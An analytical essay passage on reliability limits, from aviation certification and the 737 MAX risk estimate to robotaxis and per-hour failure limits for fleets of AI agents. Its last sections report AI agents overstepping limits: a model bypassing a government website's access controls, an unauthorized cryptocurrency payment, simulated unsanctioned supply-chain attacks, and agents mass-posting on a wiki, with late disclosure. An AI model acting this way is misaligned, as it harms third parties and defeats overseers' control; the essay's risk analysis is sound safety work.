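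(1 − *p*)(e^(−*rT*) − e^(−*r*(*T* + *t*))) ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*rT*))

The numerator is the probability that a fault exists, stays hidden for *T* hours and then appears in the next *t* hours. The denominator is the probability of getting through the first *T* hours without a failure. Since nobody knows *r*, the analyst uses the value that gives the highest probability of failure.

Suppose *p* is 90%. The chance of a failure in the next *T* hours is then at most 2.6%, compared with the ignorant observer's 50%. It is at most 7.3% over the next 10*T* hours and at most 10% over any period. This suits the legal definition of "extremely improbable" better than a failure rate does, because the definition concerns whether the failure will ever occur in the life of the fleet. But the long-run limit is only as reliable as the initial 90%, and by the formula for development methods, reaching even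 90% requires eight successes out of eight. To bring the long-run limit down to 1%, the engineers would have to be 99% sure at the start.

### How airliners became so reliable

If tests can't establish such low failure rates, the good record of airliners needs another explanation. In the open-access book *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues that the limits of engineering tests and models should make this level of reliability impossible, and that airliners reach it by means other than the official ones. *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), an earlier article by Downer, sets out the argument step by step.

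Regulators need to know a system's reliability before it enters service, and they can't test it for a billion hours. So engineers test the parts and multiply the results using a model of the system's redundancy. The answer is right only if the tests resemble real flying in every way that matters and the model includes every way the parts can fail together. Nobody can check that either condition is fully met. For example, engineers test jet engines by firing freshly killed birds into them, because thawed birds have lost moisture, but experts still argue over the species, number and speed. Small doubts like these don't matter for most machines, but they matter when the claim is less than one failure in a billion hours, because a single overlooked cause can be much more likely than that.

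Downer explains the record by arguing that regulators actually judge a new airliner by the history of older ones. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and they put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Flying a large fleet of similar aircraft also exposes failures that no test predicted, and investigators trace the causes. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight after cracks formed at the corners of their squarish windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows since. Such lessons tend to be specific, so they stay useful only if the next design is similar.

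The aviation industry has therefore learned how to make one kind of aircraft very reliable, but this doesn't give anyone a general method for predicting the reliability of new technology. Downer applies this argument mainly to nuclear power, where reactors are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record.

Downer uses Concorde as a test case because its wings, materials, speed and altitude differed from those of ordinary airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. Downer takes this as evidence that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, but one crash is weak evidence for that. At the worldwide rate of the early 1990s, about 1.5 hull losses per million flights, a fleet making 50,000 flights would still have had a 7% chance of losing at least one aircraft. The record is better evidence of how little anyone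 could have known, because 27 years of service produced too few flights to confirm or refute Concorde's safety assessment.

The argument that stable designs explain the record is plausible, but redundancy, better training and closer inspection all developed over the same decades, and their effects are hard to separate from those of stable design. The argument also leaves open how much a design can change before the old record stops applying. The 737 MAX came from one of the airliner families with the most service experience, but that experience couldn't establish that its new flight-control software was safe. Downer acknowledges in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can't define exactly what counts as a light modification, so the result depends on the manufacturer's judgment and culture.

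### What regulators claim for the number

The FAA says it introduced numerical values in 1982 to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it, and the JAA, the European body that preceded EASA, used almost the same words. The one-in-a-billion limit has only ever applied to "statistically controllable" failure conditions. Even for those, the FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone, because the analysis is too variable and uncertain. Manufacturers also have to justify their assumptions and data sources.

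The FAA and Downer agree on the central point that a calculated failure rate of 10⁻⁹ does not prove the actual rate is that low, and both give weight to experience with similar aircraft. Downer's complaint that regulators present reliability as something they can measure objectively applies more to their public assurances than to the circular.

The FAA and Downer disagree about new designs. For complex new software, the FAA accepts development assurance instead of exhaustive testing. Downer thinks that no amount of checking can replace service experience, and that regulators should have refused to certify Concorde because it was too unlike anything before it. A regulator who followed that advice strictly would reject some dangerous designs, but also some that would have been safer than the aircraft they replaced.

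Littlewood and Strigini raise a different objection, that aviation required a very low failure probability from software and then accepted evidence that couldn't demonstrate it. They quote aviation software guidance from 1985, whose writers had tried to set numerical requirements for the probability of errors remaining in a program after checking. The writers gave up because no available method could estimate that probability with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if the 10⁻⁹ limit comes from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover design mistakes as well as worn-out parts.

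The calculated figure also assumes that workers build and maintain each aircraft as approved. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. No calculation based on the approved design would have included this mistake. Downer finds it worrying because it was unusually simple for a modern airliner.

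### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis face the same statistical problem, but the accepted risk on the road is much higher, so the evidence should come sooner. A company's whole fleet runs on shared software, so its miles add up quickly. Bauranov, in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, puts the US death rate in 2025 at 1.1 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*T* rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. It would need about 2.7 billion such miles to show that its rate was ten times lower.

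Waymo, which provides more than 95% of driverless taxi rides in the United States, had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two deaths. That rate, 1.0 per 100 million miles, is slightly lower than the human average, and Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, calls it somewhat better than human drivers. But two deaths are too few to show that Waymo is safer. Average human drivers would be expected to have 2.2 deaths over the same distance, and would have two or fewer about 62% of the time. Waymo's two deaths are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about a ninth of the human average to more than three times it. Even with no more deaths, the fleet would need to reach a total of about 570 million miles to rule out a rate above the human average at 95% confidence.

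The comparison has other weaknesses. The national average includes rural roads, highways, old cars and drunk drivers, whereas Waymo's taxis work mostly in cities. A count of deaths also doesn't separate crashes that the software caused from those in which another driver hit the taxi. Less serious crashes are more common, so a fleet can show a difference in those much sooner, but the result applies to deaths only if fatal crashes fall in the same proportion.

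Waymo also keeps updating its software, so it is unclear how many of the miles count as evidence about the current version. Miles driven with an old version are relevant only if the new one behaves similarly. Downer's point about stable designs applies here on a much shorter timescale. Because the cars share software, they can also repeat the same mistake across the fleet. Bauranov reports that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

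Outsiders also cannot be sure they are seeing every failure. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, then a Waymo competitor, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet (6 meters) while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Federal reporting rules cover crashes but not near misses, sensor failures or system shutdowns, which in aviation are often the first sign of a fault.

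The aviation limit would be far harder to demonstrate with such a fleet. At an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition. Waymo's 200 million miles took eight million hours at that speed, while demonstrating the aviation limit would take three billion hours, or 75 billion miles.

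### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine-learning components in aircraft raise the same difficulty, and development assurance, the usual alternative to testing, doesn't fit them well. It relies on tracing each requirement to the part of the program that carries it out, which engineers can't do when a component's behavior comes from millions of parameters learned from examples.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore proposes adding learning assurance. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures how the trained model performs on data it has not seen. The paper accepts that engineers may never understand a model's inner workings well enough to remove all doubt about it. The manufacturer then has to control the remaining risk from outside the model, for example by monitoring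 its output and switching to a conventional backup when the output looks wrong. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

A backup reduces how reliable the model itself must be shown to be. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar policy in British nuclear guidance, which never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 each time it was needed, so plants also needed other protection. Suppose a model fails dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor and backup together fail to rescue the aircraft at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the two are independent, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating the first figure would take 300,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 test units could complete in under two weeks. Demonstrating the second would take 30,000 successful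 rescues, many of which engineers could simulate.

These figures are illustrative, and the manufacturer would still have to show that the systems fail independently. Fog that causes errors in a camera-based landing system is likely to cause errors in a backup that uses the same cameras, however different its software is. A backup guided by radio signals would avoid that shared cause, but the engineers would still have to look for others, such as a common power supply or a monitor that fails to flag the model's wrong answer because it looks plausible.

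## What happens when a fault is found in a flying fleet

Aircraft in service develop faults that were missed or considered too unlikely to matter during certification analysis. When a manufacturer or airline reports one, regulators again calculate risk from rate and exposure to decide whether to order a repair and how long the fleet may fly before airlines finish it.

Until 2011, the FAA had a formal method for these decisions only for engines. Engineers otherwise relied on judgment and, very loosely, on the certification guidance, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. In November 2011, the first edition of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* replaced this with a standard calculation. The FAA released a draft revision for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance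 for Public Comment* (2025).

### From a fault to a number of deaths

The calculation multiplies the expected number of faults by the harm that each is likely to do:

expected deaths = rate of the fault × fleet flight hours × chance that the fault causes an accident × deaths per accident

The draft handbook works through an invented example, a 74-seat airliner whose entertainment system has a capacitor that can short-circuit and start a fire.

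1. **Aircraft affected.** The fleet will average 335 aircraft over its remaining life, including those not yet built.
2. **Hours flown.** Each flies 2.1 hours a day, and the last will retire in 33 years. That gives about 8.5 million flight hours.
3. **Rate of the fault.** Nine capacitors have short-circuited in 8.64 million hours, a rate of 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fleet can expect about nine more.
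4. **Chance of an accident.** One of the nine burned through its case. The engineer judges that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire and that nine such fires in ten would bring the aircraft down. Together these give a chance of about 0.005.
5. **Deaths per accident.** Past crashes of this kind killed 68% of the people on board on average, or 53 of the 78 on this aircraft.

If nobody fixes the fault, the expected toll across the fleet is therefore 0.044 crashes and 2.3 deaths. The FAA weights each accident by the share of people on board it kills, so that small aircraft count as much as large ones. This gives a fleet risk of 0.03 weighted accidents. The individual risk, one person's chance of dying per hour on board, is 3.5 × 10⁻⁹.

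The one-in-20 figure is the least certain and comes from engineering judgment. The worksheet printed with the same example gives one in four for that step, which would raise the fleet risk to about 0.15.

Some faults need a different calculation. Failure from metal fatigue becomes more likely as an aircraft ages, so the engineer estimates the chance for each aircraft separately and adds the results. A design error is present in every aircraft from the start, so it has no rate of its own. The engineer instead uses the rate of the event that makes the error dangerous, such as a sensor failure.

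The FAA tells engineers to use best estimates at every step, without adding a margin for caution, because exaggerated risks would divert effort from real ones. For a fault that has never occurred in *T* hours, it suggests a rate of 0.693/*T*, at which the fleet would have had a 50% chance of seeing no occurrences. The 95% bound of 3/*T* from the previous section is more than four times as high. Best estimates help the FAA rank faults, but they give no protection when a single important input is badly wrong.

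### The FAA's thresholds

The 2011 handbook and the 2025 draft share the main thresholds, which the FAA calls guidelines.

| Measure | Guideline | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life | 0.02 weighted accidents | The fault probably needs a mandatory correction |
| Individual risk if nobody corrects the fault | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | The same |
| Fleet risk while airlines make the correction | 3 deaths | The correction is too slow |
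| Individual risk during that time | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | The FAA considers urgent action |
| Individual risk during that time | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | The aircraft should not carry airline passengers at all |

The 2011 edition allows 0.04 accidents for fleets that mainly do other work, such as carrying cargo. For aircraft with 150 or more people on board, the draft replaces the limit of 0.02 accidents with a limit of three expected deaths, which is the same risk at exactly 150 people.

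The FAA certifies aircraft against a fixed rate, but its fleet guideline limits the number of accidents. The rate the guideline allows therefore depends on how many hours the fleet has left to fly. With ten million hours left, the guideline's 0.02 accidents corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, twice the certification limit for one failure condition. With a billion hours left, it corresponds to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a fiftieth of the limit. A failure condition that met the limit at certification can therefore need a mandatory correction if engineers find it in a fleet with many hours left.

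The individual guideline protects people who fly on aircraft from small fleets. Ten aircraft with a dangerous fault might fly too few hours for the expected number of accidents to reach 0.02, even if every flight carried an unacceptable risk.

### How long a fleet may keep flying

Repairing a whole fleet takes months or years. In the capacitor example, the manufacturer needs a year to prepare replacement parts and airlines have two more to install them, so the average aircraft flies for two years with the fault. The expected total over that period is 0.003 weighted accidents, well within the guideline. The FAA still wants the work done as soon as reasonably practical.

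EASA's guidance on correcting defects, which accompanies point 21.A.3B of the EU's certification rules, connects the estimated risk directly with the time allowed. Some of its values are:

| Rate at which the fault would destroy aircraft, per hour | Average flying time allowed per aircraft | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
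| 10⁻⁵ | 15 hours | Return to base |

The rate multiplied by the hours is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in every row, so each aircraft has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being lost to the fault before it is repaired. Airlines therefore have a tenth of the time to repair a fault that is ten times as risky.

Unlike the FAA's guideline of three deaths, EASA's relation doesn't depend on fleet size. If each aircraft used its full allowance, the expected number of accidents during one repair program would be 0.015 for a fleet of 100 and 0.75 for a fleet of 5,000. But both methods allow a fleet to fly for a limited time at a risk that would be unacceptable in a new design, and in both, an error in the estimated rate makes the allowed time wrong.

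### How Boeing classed the 737 MAX's software

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, and MCAS was meant to compensate by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even in normal flight.

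Boeing classed such an activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize the movement as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already trained for, and stop it. The limit was therefore 10⁻⁵ per flight hour instead of 10⁻⁹. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which would have ruled out relying on one sensor, also did not apply.

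Boeing had evidence against this assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in late 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to recognize a runaway stabilizer and react, while FAA guidance gives pilots four, and the pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines.

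When Boeing later changed MCAS during flight testing, it did not repeat the failure analysis. It had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. In its review of combined failures, it accepted the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other because it considered that sequence extremely improbable. But it had not analyzed a false reading from one sensor alone, which was enough to trigger MCAS.

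After the first crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the MCAS software and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". On that view, the pilot was the backup if the sensor failed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew manual, with the FAA's agreement, so pilots did not know about it before the crash.

### The estimate after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS by name.

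On 3 December, the FAA calculated the risk that remained with the directive in force. It assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, and estimated that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The committee estimates that those accidents would kill more than 2,900 people, or about 190 per accident, including some on the ground.

The committee says the estimate covered a 30-year fleet life, while other accounts give 45 years. The conversion below to an hourly rate assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

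| Period | Fleet flight hours | Fatal accidents per flight hour | Multiple of the 10⁻⁹ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 36 |
| 45 years | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 24 |

By the FAA's own figures, then, the risk from MCAS was at least 24 times the certification limit. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, made the same comparison at a hearing in December 2019 (*The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The fleet risk was also about 770 times the handbook's guideline of 0.02, so a mandatory correction was necessary. The FAA had already decided to require a design change, and it expected Boeing to have one by July 2019.

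Whether the fleet could keep flying in the meantime was a separate decision, and the estimate was much less alarming for that purpose. The individual risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour was below the lowest of the handbook's guidelines for individual risk. EASA's relation would have allowed roughly 17 months or more for a repair. If the fleet kept growing at the same pace, the expected deaths from December to July are between three and five. That is near or somewhat above the handbook's guideline of three, which was a reason to hurry but not an obvious reason to ground the aircraft.

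FlightGlobal reports that the FAA's review board considered the directive and Boeing's advice to pilots sufficient until the new software was ready. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. The committee thought the FAA and Boeing were gambling with the public's safety.

Boeing meanwhile delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. The FAA completed a further risk analysis on 12 March and grounded the fleet the next day, after China and the EU had done so.

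### Which inputs were wrong

The committee mainly criticizes the assumption that pilots would succeed 99% of the time. It calls this a gross overestimate because a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

We can test this by working backward from the FAA's figures. If one false activation of MCAS in 100 causes a crash, nothing else prevents an accident, and crashes occur 2.4 to 3.6 times per hundred million hours, then false activations must occur 2.4 to 3.6 times per million hours. Assuming steady deliveries from May 2017 and 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, the fleet had flown roughly half a million hours by the first crash and 850,000 by the second. At the implied rate, it should have had two or three false activations by the second crash.

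The fleet had three of these faults. One occurred on the evening before the Lion Air crash, when MCAS activated on the same aircraft with a different crew, who landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The implied rate of the fault was therefore about right, as expected if the FAA took it from the fleet's record, which the handbook recommends. The rate was also comfortably within the limit for a major failure condition. But two of the three crews lost the aircraft. If crews fail one time in 100, the chance that at least two of three fail is about 3 in 10,000.

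Only the Ethiopian crew flew after the directive, so the other two cases are weaker evidence against a figure that assumed pilots had read the directive. Those two were still the only real emergencies the FAA could have based the figure on in December 2018, and one of them had ended in a crash. If the FAA had used one in two instead, the estimate would have risen to 770 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The individual risk would have been 1.2 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, above the level at which the FAA considers urgent action. Under EASA's relation, each aircraft could have flown for about 80 to 130 hours, or 10 to 15 days.

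A simpler check supports the same conclusion. One crash in half a million hours is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 50 times the FAA's estimate. One event is weak evidence for any particular rate, but at the FAA's rate, the fleet had less than a 2% chance of a crash in its first half million hours. Under the draft handbook, engineers are supposed to apply their estimates to the fleet's past flying and compare the result with what happened. The FAA could have answered that the directive had changed the risk, but in that case the estimate depended almost entirely on how much a written reminder would help.

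The committee also criticizes the growth of the fleet, since every aircraft delivered without a fix added exposure. The growth mattered less than the error about pilots. The fleet flew about 340,000 hours between the two crashes, and would still have flown about 260,000 if Boeing had stopped deliveries after the first.

### The National Academies' review

Congress ordered an outside review in 2020 because of the MAX estimate. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found the method's basic structure reasonable, including the chain of events from a fault to an accident and the way the FAA defines fleet and individual risk. It criticized the inputs and how the FAA uses the results.

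The FAA compared a single best estimate with its guidelines and had no explicit rule for handling uncertainty. In the MAX calculation, such a rule could have made the review board consider a range of crew failure rates. The individual risk would have exceeded 10⁻⁶ if only about 28% of crews failed, or 42% if the estimate covered 45 years, and one failure in two known cases was too little evidence to rule out rates that high.

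The Academies also found that the FAA had based its risk levels on accidents from 2002 to 2006 and never updated them. After the engineer who developed the method retired, the agency had only one expert in it left. The 2025 draft recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, such as human reliability. It also lowers the guideline for the initial response after a first fatal crash from three expected deaths to one. By the FAA's original estimate, the MAX fleet would have reached one expected death in two to three months.

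Neither edition gives a risk level at which the FAA should ground a fleet. The National Academies think engineers shouldn't be given such a threshold. Only the head of the FAA can order a grounding. The review says this decision needs room for judgment, but that senior officials must see and understand the calculation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine which senior FAA leaders had known about the December estimate. The official in charge of aviation safety said he was not familiar with its details.

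### Grounding as a limit on exposure

A repair lowers the accident rate, while grounding a fleet stops its exposure, much as withdrawing an AI model does. Grounding therefore works even if nobody yet knows how to fix the fault or how high the rate is. When the FAA grounded the MAX, the 387 aircraft were flying about 3,200 hours a day. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, the fleet would have had another crash about every five months, and more often as it grew. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

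Those aircraft all had the same design error from their first flights, but the crashes came 19 weeks apart. The error became dangerous only when a sensor gave a false reading, and sensors on different aircraft failed at different times. The FAA therefore had time to act after the first crash, but it did not use that time to ground the fleet.

If the software had instead failed on a particular date, or in response to a signal that every aircraft received, the first sign of the fault could have been the loss of every MAX in the air. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year is in the air about a third of the time, so around 130 of the 387 would have been lost. Grounding the rest would have protected them from the same failure, but too late to prevent most of the deaths.

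## Deriving a limit per agent-hour for a fleet of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with limited human direction, using software tools to do things such as run code or send email. Its developer can run many copies at once, all with the same learned parameters. An agent-hour is one hour of operation by one copy, the nearest equivalent of a flight hour.

The British regulators started with an accident rate, took the share caused by aircraft systems, and divided it among a hundred failure conditions. Repeating the derivation for agents also requires a unit and a fleet size, because a larger fleet has more accidents at the same rate. Agents have no settled accident rate, even to the nearest power of ten, so the tolerable total has to come from another source.

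The result depends heavily on the inputs. In an illustrative fleet of a million copies running for 180 days, a failure condition at aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur about four times. In Lloyd and Tye's fleet of a hundred aircraft, the same condition had a 1% chance of ever occurring. Matching that 1% in the agent fleet would require a limit of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour.

### Hours, tasks, actions or tokens

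Aviation can count hours because an hour in one airliner is much like an hour in another, but agent-hours vary more. If a new model works five times as fast and each task is as risky as before, its accident rate per agent-hour is five times as high, even though it causes no more accidents for the same amount of work.

| Unit | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hour | Adds up across a fleet and compares directly with a flight hour | A faster model looks more dangerous |
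| Task | Matches what users want done | One task takes seconds and another takes days |
| Action | Closest to the moment when harm happens | Most actions are harmless, but a few can do great damage |
| Token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes) | Easy for developers to count | A model that writes out longer reasoning looks safer |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. A single limit per turn would ignore this variation, whereas a limit of 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour allows a catastrophic-failure probability of 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ for a 45-second turn and 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, sixty times as much, for a 45-minute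 one.

Counting actions is better justified, because some actions do much more harm than others. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, from agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These actions resemble landings, whose risk the FAA doesn't average over the whole flight. For example, if an agent makes 100 tool calls an hour, an average of 0.8 of them are irreversible, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour becomes 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per irreversible action.

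But a limit per irreversible action would miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might read a password in one harmless-looking call and misuse it in another. Anthropic's model Claude made the classifications, often without seeing what happened outside the call. Anthropic cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can count those agents' actions more easily than their tasks or hours.

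### Does the risk grow with the length of a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed measuring exposure by the amount of work instead of the time on the clock. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used results from METR, an organization that tests agents on tasks and records how long people need for them. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, where a minute means the amount that a person would do in that time. If *t* is the time a person would need for the task:

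chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, this was 59 minutes. With that half-life, the formula gives an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks and a 99% success rate on tasks of about 51 seconds. METR's own estimate of the task length for 80% success was 15 minutes, not far from the formula's 19.

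If dangerous failures also depended on the amount of work, a fast agent would have more exposure per clock hour than a slow one. But most failed tasks harm nobody, so the half-life doesn't give a rate of catastrophes. Anthropic cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Taken literally, a five-hour half-life would keep the chance of failure below one in a billion only on tasks a person could finish in 26 millionths of a second. The data can't support extrapolating that far. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is the source of Ord's data, could not confidently measure the task length for even a 95% success rate.

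Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same results with a Weibull curve, in which a parameter *k* shows whether the failure rate falls during a task (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1). Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents were around 0.6. But METR's own curve fitted slightly better, and the two reasonable curves disagreed even about failures as common as one in a hundred. The Weibull curve put the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicted.

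*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that neither curve can establish a falling failure rate. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, with a constant failure rate in each kind. Most successes on long tasks come from the easy kind, so the overall success rate falls more slowly than a single constant failure rate predicts. The failure rate then seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

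Repeated runs help distinguish the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it is less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. An apparent rise could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them, and the existing data can't rule this out.

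Whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task matters because an hourly limit averages over whole tasks. When failures are rare, the average rate per hour of work is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1), where *t* is the task length. Moving a fleet from one-hour to ten-hour tasks would cut the rate by 60% if *k* were 0.6, but multiply it by ten if *k* were 2. Zhao's median *k* for leading models in the newer data is close to 2. It's unclear whether dangerous failures follow either pattern. The agent-hour is still the most convenient unit for a fleet total, but anyone setting a limit should state the agent speed and typical task length it is based on, just as aircraft safety assessments are based on an average flight.

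### What counts as one type

Aircraft of one type share a certified design, but an agent's behavior depends on its parameters, instructions, tools and permissions, and on any software that monitors or blocks its actions. Customers can change several of these without telling the developer.

Developers also replace the parameters quickly. OpenAI's flagship model in mid-October 2026 was GPT-6 Astra, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, already includes GPT-6.2 Astra with a date of 17 November. A new version can be worse in some respects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI ran those tests with one of the model's safeguards,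 the software that normally blocks such attacks, switched off.

A workable definition of a type is one version of a model's parameters together with the safeguards its developer requires. Any change to either would start a new type. Tools and instructions are then operating conditions that the safety assessment has to cover, much as an aircraft's assessment covers different flights and weather. If every combination of model, tools and instructions were a separate type, each would have little exposure and therefore a loose limit, even though a fault in the shared parameters could affect all of them. Treating all of a developer's models as one type would count experience with an old version as evidence about a new one that behaves differently.

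### How many agent-hours a fleet runs

Public statistics include airlines' flight hours, but most available figures for AI agents describe individual runs rather than a fleet's total hours. One of the few counts comes from OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) from its employees' coding agents in five months, according to IT Brief UK.

Converting that count to hours requires knowing how long each trajectory lasted. If 30 million trajectories each lasted 45 seconds, the median length of a turn in Claude Code, they would total 375,000 agent-hours. At 45 minutes each, they would total 22.5 million, more than a quarter of the 78.3 million hours that all large jets flew in 2025. The count of 30 million and both durations are assumptions. A trajectory may contain many turns, and OpenAI's agents may run for more or less time than Anthropic's.

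The public fleets are presumably larger. The next table is an illustration that assumes each user runs an agent for 2.4 hours a day, a tenth of the time, and each version stays in service for 180 days.

| Users | Copies running on average | Agent-hours in 180 days | Compared with all large jets in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | About half |
| 10 million | 1 million | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 55 times |
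| 1 billion | 100 million | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 5,500 times |

The calculations below use the middle case. Its exposure is about three and a half times the earlier estimate for all A320s delivered and on order over their working lives. The copies would accumulate as many hours in a little over three days as the world's airliners fly in a year.

Some of these hours might not belong in the total, since people supervise many agents. Anthropic estimates that 73% of its customers' tool calls have a human in the loop in some way. If that share also applied to hours and supervisors reliably prevented every catastrophe, the exposure would fall to 27% of the total and the limit could be almost four times looser. But supervision is often less thorough than that. A separate Anthropic analysis found that people using Claude Code made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how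 to do it, such as which commands to run. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Leaving out supervised hours would repeat Boeing's mistake of counting on pilots to stop MCAS.

### Looking for an accident rate

Calculating an accident rate for agents requires a count of accidents and the number of agent-hours over which they occurred, but the published records mostly give only the count.

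According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 2026. In one, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made an unauthorized payment. The number of cases isn't enough to calculate a rate per agent-hour, because the rate also depends on how long the agents ran. Nineteen cases would be a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per agent-hour if the agents had run for a million hours in total, but 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ if they had run for ten billion.

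The count is also uncertain. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. It also failed to disclose one episode at the time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone compiling an accident rate would have to decide whether to count this as one accident, 17,000 accidents or, since the harm was slight, none.

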